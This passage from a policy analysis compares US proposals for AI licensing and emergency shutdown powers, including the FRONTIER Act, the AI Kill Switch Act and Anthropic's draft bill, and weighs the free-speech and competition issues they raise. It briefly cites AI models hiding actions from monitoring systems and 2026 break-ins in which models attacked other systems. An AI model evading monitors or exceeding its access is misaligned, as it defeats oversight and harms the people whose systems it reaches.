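The FRONTIER Act therefore includes other enforcement measures besides fines. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to make the company comply. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years, a penalty that an executive can't pass on to the company.

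Daily fines are badly suited to open-weight releases, because the first day of a release may lead to most of the damage. A developer that took its download page down after 24 hours could argue that the violation had ended and that it owed only one day's fine. A licensing law would do better to set a single large penalty for releasing weights without permission, perhaps as a share of the company's turnover.

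### Who could order a shutdown

Besides the two House bills, at least two other proposals would let the government stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. By 14 September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

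Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that, under the draft, Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge to shut down a model, even if they thought the danger was imminent.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate talks, as of September | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The government; agency not reported | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
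| On what finding | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed means | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model is unsafe | A danger similar to the FRONTIER Act's |
| For how long | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated | Not reported | Not reported |
| Review | Hearing within the department, then a court | Reconsideration by the department; appeals court | Federal court | Judge decides first |

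The FRONTIER Act's procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the company the evidence and justify the order.
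3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A model could thus be offline for 45 days before a judge could consider anything except a constitutional claim. By comparison, the export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The Secretary could also choose the person who conducts the hearing.

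Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could apparently go to the federal appeals court in Washington straight away, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But if it lost, the order would have no set end date.

The two bills also cover different dangers. The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, but a small one is enough, such as a model hiding a single action from a monitoring system without harming anyone. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had never misbehaved. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before any harm if the danger was large and imminent enough.

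It is doubtful whether the Kill Switch Act would have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not offered that model to outsiders and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from covered incidents. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. That answer deals with the testing exclusion, but not with the fact that the model had not been offered to outsiders.

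The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some shutdowns like that of Fable and Mythos in June. But an administration could still send an export letter citing concerns about foreign intelligence, which is close to one of the grounds given in June.

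Anthropic lost two models to an order that no judge had approved, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval. Its spokesperson said it had been promoting the ideas in its draft since June, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so officials can practically go to one first when the developer has given notice of a launch and the model is not yet out. When a model is already attacking other people's systems, a day is too long to wait, and officials should be able to act first and go to the judge immediately afterwards.

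None of these emergency powers depends on whether a model has a licence. Under a licensing system, officials could stop a model by showing that it needed a licence and didn't have one, which a court could usually decide from documents. They would have to prove an imminent catastrophe only to stop a licensed model.

The details may well change. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Politico reported in November, as Lau and colleagues note, that Representative Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and might go ahead without Obernolte.

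### Developers in other countries

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act cover models in "interstate or foreign commerce", so by their terms they would apply to a foreign company that sold access to Americans. Collecting a fine would be hard, though, if the company had no American assets. Officials would have more success with the American businesses it relied on, such as hosting companies and payment processors. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law", which often means with the foreign government's help.

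An American developer might also move abroad. If only training needed a licence, the company could train its model in a country that didn't require one and sell it in the United States. A release licence would close this gap, because the company would still have to apply before serving American customers. The authority could reject any developer that could not show it had trained its model under comparable precautions. But if the company gave up the American market, or published the weights from abroad, it would no longer need the authority's approval.

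Chips give the United States some influence over developers that never sell anything there. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. The department could similarly attach conditions to chip export licences that require foreign hosts to report large training runs or refuse unlicensed ones. The Megaspeed case suggests that some hosts would be hard to police, and the conditions would not affect a developer that used Chinese chips.

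Countries with similar laws could recognise each other's licences, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market. Aviation authorities already largely rely on each other's certificates. The danger is that one regulator's mistake can spread, as it did when other countries accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a faulty design. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European officials later reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again.

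AI authorities could similarly share test results but keep the power to refuse or suspend a model in their own countries. Full recognition of foreign approvals would encourage developers to apply wherever approval was easiest. It would also require countries to test for the same things, and an American official could learn little about catastrophic risks from a Chinese filing number. Even sharing results would be difficult while the main American cyber benchmark is classified, because a foreign authority would have to trust a score without seeing the test.

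## Competition, political control and free speech

An authority that can refuse a licence decides which companies may sell their models, and when. Established developers might use that power to keep out newcomers, and officials might use it against companies they dislike. In the United States, a refusal could also violate the constitutional right to free speech.

### Licences as protection from competitors

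Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Drawing on that experience, he argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that AI licences would mainly enrich the companies that held them. Broadcasting licences originally came with expectations about fairness, competition and diverse voices, but the industry gradually persuaded officials to weaken or drop those expectations. The licences kept competitors out, and the holders used the resulting wealth to gain political influence. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned that licensing would concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one of a few popular models could affect every product built on it.

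Radio licensing is an imperfect comparison. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away, but an AI authority could license every model that passed its tests. China's regulator has approved hundreds of services, so requiring approval doesn't by itself limit a market to a few companies. Wheeler expects people to get around AI licences by using free open models, much as pirate broadcasters avoid radio licences. If he is right, an AI licence would protect its holder from competition less than a radio licence does.

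The cost of applying could still keep newcomers out. Suppose an application costs $10 million and takes 60 days. The $10 million is 1% of the annual budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. A start-up with enough money to last a year would also spend a sixth of it while waiting.

Supporters of regulation usually reply that small companies would be exempt. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act covers developers with substantial AI research budgets so that "smaller innovators" can avoid the red tape. A licensing law with a similar threshold would burden established companies and let smaller rivals release models without a license. OpenAI has turned against licensing, which is some evidence that established companies don't always expect to gain from it.

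The exemption may not last, because a fixed threshold for models eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If the law also covers start-ups with small but dangerous models, it should make applying affordable for them. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue and run the tests for small applicants at its own expense.

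Established companies could also influence what the tests measure. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because officials tend to defer to regulated companies that know more than they do. He is at least as worried about lobbying by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to push for delays or restrictions. Publishing the tests' methods and inviting outside researchers to criticise them would help limit this influence, although the authority would have to keep some test questions secret.

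### Who gains from a research exemption

A start-up benefits from an exemption that lets it build and test a model before paying for a licence application, but it usually needs to sell that model soon afterwards. A large laboratory can support itself with income from its licensed models while it uses an unlicensed one internally to write code, generate training data and help design the next model. An exemption that covers all internal use is therefore worth much more to the large laboratory.

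Ending the exemption when staff start using the model for ordinary work would remove most of that advantage. Strict conditions on testing would favour the large laboratory again, because it can afford them more easily. If small developers and universities used a government testing facility instead, the authority would have to allocate time there by published rules. Otherwise it could also use the queue to favour particular companies.

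### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 followed a political dispute. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it rejected contract terms the Pentagon wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that some people saw the order as further punishment. The government gave security reasons but has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't rule out either motive.

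Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical examples of how officials could use secret standards. They could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it a new model before an election, while denying the model to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor, perhaps a company the president's family had invested in. Conner also fears secret demands about what models may say, since Trump has already signed an order against "woke AI". He presents no evidence that officials have done any of these things, but under secret rules the public might not find out.

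Even so, some authority needs to be able to stop a dangerous release. While objecting to the order against its own models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An October opinion piece in Common Dreams calls for mandatory federal licences, but warns that no administration should be able to use them to extract favours such as unrestricted military access to models.

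Congress would not prevent abuse just by refusing to create a licence, since the government restricted Fable 5 without a licensing law. A licensing statute could give officials less discretion than they have now if it included these safeguards and stopped them from using other laws to avoid it:

- **Published criteria.** Officials would have to state which dangers they test for and what result leads to refusal. They could keep the test questions secret, but not the standard.
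- **Written reasons.** A refusal would have to set out the evidence and what the developer could change. If some evidence was classified, cleared representatives of the company could see it.
- **Deadlines.** An official who wanted to hurt a company could do so by never answering, so the law would need a time limit even for difficult cases.
- **Appeal.** Somebody other than the official who signed the refusal would have to be able to overturn it, and quickly enough to matter commercially.
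- **An independent agency.** Commissioners from both parties, with fixed terms, would be harder to pressure than a cabinet member. But Trump has dismissed members of several such commissions despite laws meant to protect them, so the other safeguards should not depend on this one.

The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, includes several of these safeguards. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Commerce Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The Secretary would also have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days and publish every final order, with redactions where necessary. However, the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish the provisional order that can take a model offline for the first 45 days. The Secretary would have to consult a new official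 for AI security, but the Secretary would appoint that official, who could not veto an order. Conner would go further by considering whether to let Congress override a restriction.

A company that thought officials had singled it out could also sue for unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her claim proceed because one person can sue as a "class of one" if officials had no rational basis for treating her differently. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think an AI developer would be very unlikely to win such a case, especially if officials had documented their reasons. If officials kept their decisions secret, the developer would also struggle to find out how they had treated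 its competitors.

### Bernstein's encryption program

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a model would be a form of prior restraint if releasing a model is speech, which the Supreme Court has not settled.

The closest case concerned another export licence. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence. He argued that the rules prevented him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that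 the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for prompt decisions or review by a court.

The ruling is not binding, so it is less of a threat to AI licensing than it may seem. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. The ruling was also narrow, because it concerned source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read.

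Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, since engineers write them, discuss them and teach them to students. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, since weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them for their ideas. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. But the court expressed no opinion on object code, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest.

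### Why a release licence might survive

Mark and Scher's main argument doesn't depend on weights being unprotected. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, but they advise legislators to assume that courts will treat models as speech and to write the law accordingly. Courts sometimes allow a licensing scheme for speech if it has four safeguards:

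1. The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with the case for making developers prove that their models are safe. A statute might satisfy both aims by requiring developers to supply test results and requiring officials to defend any refusal in court. The second safeguard would make it risky for officials to leave an open-weight developer waiting indefinitely.

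The court would then ask whether the law restricts particular content. A rule that applied regardless of the model's message would face "intermediate scrutiny", under which the government must show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect safety-test requirements to meet this standard. They cite cases in which courts upheld limits on software based on its function, including one over an engineer's indictment for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

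A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content. Courts would apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. Governments rarely pass this test, but the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on speech in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a group that wanted to train designated terrorist organisations in law and peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could justify stopping a model that would help terrorists make pathogens. They are less confident that it would cover the danger of people losing control of an AI system, which some judges may find too abstract.

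A contrary view starts from *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court never withdrew that ruling, though it added that what the code does affects how far the government may regulate it. Critics of licensing could extend the argument to model weights, since a model's function is to produce language and its functional and expressive parts may therefore be impossible to separate. The First Amendment also protects listeners, and Mark and Scher cite the scholar Eugene Volokh's point that this covers even the words of foreign propagandists and the dead. On this view, refusing to license a model would deprive the public of everything the model might have produced. Requiring safety training could also change a model's political answers as a side effect, which would bring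 officials closer to censorship.

The contrary view is strongest for a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. It is weaker for a company that sells an agent capable of breaking into computer systems, because officials would be objecting to what the agent does. A licensing law would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it had officials test for dangerous actions without judging opinions.

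### Classifying research

A law that made AI research secret would face a much harder test. Mark and Scher compare such a law to the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear research is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Forbidding a scientist to publish a paper is a classic prior restraint, and courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration failed to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

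The government's argument did persuade one federal judge, who in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence, but stolen credentials and deleted records do far less damage than a hydrogen bomb. A court would also want to know why one particular paper was so dangerous. Legislators therefore have a constitutional reason to write a research exemption, in addition to the practical need for testing. A licence that covers the release of weights but not papers or training methods avoids the restriction that judges are most likely to strike down.

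### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher think no American agency has the power to run a general licensing scheme for AI models. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that a law on power-plant pollution did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country from coal to other sources of energy. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion that year, so a court would almost certainly call AI licensing a major question.

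Existing laws are poorly suited to licensing AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for parts of his 2023 order on AI, but Congress wrote that law mainly to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. Mark and Scher acknowledge that nobody challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it. The Trump administration could defend its use of export law by arguing that courts usually give presidents more freedom on national security, but that argument would support restrictions on foreigners better than a licence for sales to Americans.

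A new agency would also need time to write its rules. A major federal regulation can go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. Together, these could take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from both steps.

Exempting the agency from White House review would save time and make political interference harder. Exempting it from public comment is more doubtful, because officials could then change the standard without warning, which published criteria are meant to prevent. Congress could let the agency adopt an urgent rule immediately but have the rule expire after six months unless the agency had taken comments and confirmed it.

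The Constitution also requires fair treatment when officials take away something a company is entitled to, which would probably include a licence already granted. The company would normally get notice and a hearing before losing the licence. Courts make exceptions for emergencies and have let officials seize diseased food without a hearing first. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, so that a developer doesn't acquire a permanent entitlement. Expiry dates would make old approvals easier to review, but would also give officials regular chances to pressure the holder.

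### Licensed private verifiers

The main alternative would have government-licensed private organisations examine developers. Ball proposed a voluntary version in April 2025. A developer could choose an organisation, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The FRONTIER Act would instead make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

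| | Ball's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that volunteer | Every very large frontier developer |
| Who gets legal protection | The developer, for misuse by customers | The verifier, for nearly all claims over catastrophic harm |
| What happens to a bad verifier | It loses its licence, and its clients lose their protection | It loses its licence |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | Nobody under the scheme itself | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |

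Supporters emphasise flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards fixed in law. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, favours competition between verifiers because it could lead them to improve their methods without waiting for a new regulation.

Private verification does the most to limit political control, because no official would decide on each release and a developer that thought one verifier was biased could hire another. But the government would still choose the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's appointee would decide whether a verifier was independent of the industry and had an adequate plan, and could revoke the verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. An administration could put pressure on a developer by threatening the verifier that had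 approved its models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, objects in its title that the bill does little to set up the office that would license verifiers.

The competition problem would partly move to the market for verifiers. Developers would choose their own, so a lenient verifier might attract the most business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Ball responds that every client of a verifier would lose its legal protection if the verifier lost its licence, so careful companies would avoid lax verifiers. That might work with ten verifiers, but if there were only two, revoking one licence could remove protection from half the industry, and officials would hesitate to do it.

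The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a different reason to be strict. If a model they have verified turns out to be inadequately protected, they would lose their licence unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill would also make them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The public would see redacted copies of their reports, and Congress's auditors would review the market every year.

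Verifiers also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of these people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the board, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would make verifiers more independent but would also make hiring harder.

Free speech would be less of a problem because neither scheme requires permission before a release. A developer could publish a model and argue with its verifier afterwards. An emergency order from the Secretary would raise the constitutional questions again, and would need much the same safeguards as refusing a licence.

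Accounting Today published the objection that the FRONTIER Act responds to dangers only after somebody discovers them. That is a little unfair, since verifiers would examine a company's precautions before anything had gone wrong. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not stop the release on its own authority. It would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, and because a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, the release could come before the referral.
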